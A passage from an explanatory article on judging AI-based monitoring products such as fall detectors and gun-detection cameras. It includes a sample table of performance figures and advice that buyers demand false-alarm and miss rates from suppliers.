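| False alarms per room per day | 0.14 (412 in 2,900 room-days, including nights) |
| Real events tested | 30 falls by 19 residents, 28 detected |
| How the testers knew about the falls | Staff reports, plus a review of all recordings from six rooms |
| Excluded conditions | Bathrooms, shared rooms, beds outside the marked area |
| Time out of action | 1.2% of sensor-hours, including pauses by staff |
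| Time until help arrived | Within 20 minutes in 38 of 40 drills |
| Version tested | 4.2, installed in all test rooms since March |

Augusto and colleagues argued in 2011 that suppliers of ambient systems should have to state the average time before failure and sign a service-level agreement, a contract that sets minimum performance. They noted that marketing describes what an intelligent system can do but never its pitfalls.

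Nobody can work out from the figures that two gun-detection companies gave Undark how many guns their software missed or how many false alerts each camera produced. ZeroEyes gave the number of guns it had identified, real and fake, and Omnilert said that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its software. The nearest thing to a false-alert count for Omnilert came from Maryland's inspector general, after the handcuffing at Kenwood. At least one maker of fall detectors has reported a sensitivity, but the figure came from staged falls. Companies can disclose both how often incidents happen and how much the system is used, as Waymo does by publishing its crash rates and mileage.

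Besides reading what suppliers choose to publish, buyers can ask existing customers for their alert logs and make the answers in the table part of the contract. An honest supplier would lose very little by offering a 30-day trial in the buyer's own building, with a right to cancel if false alarms exceed the agreed number.
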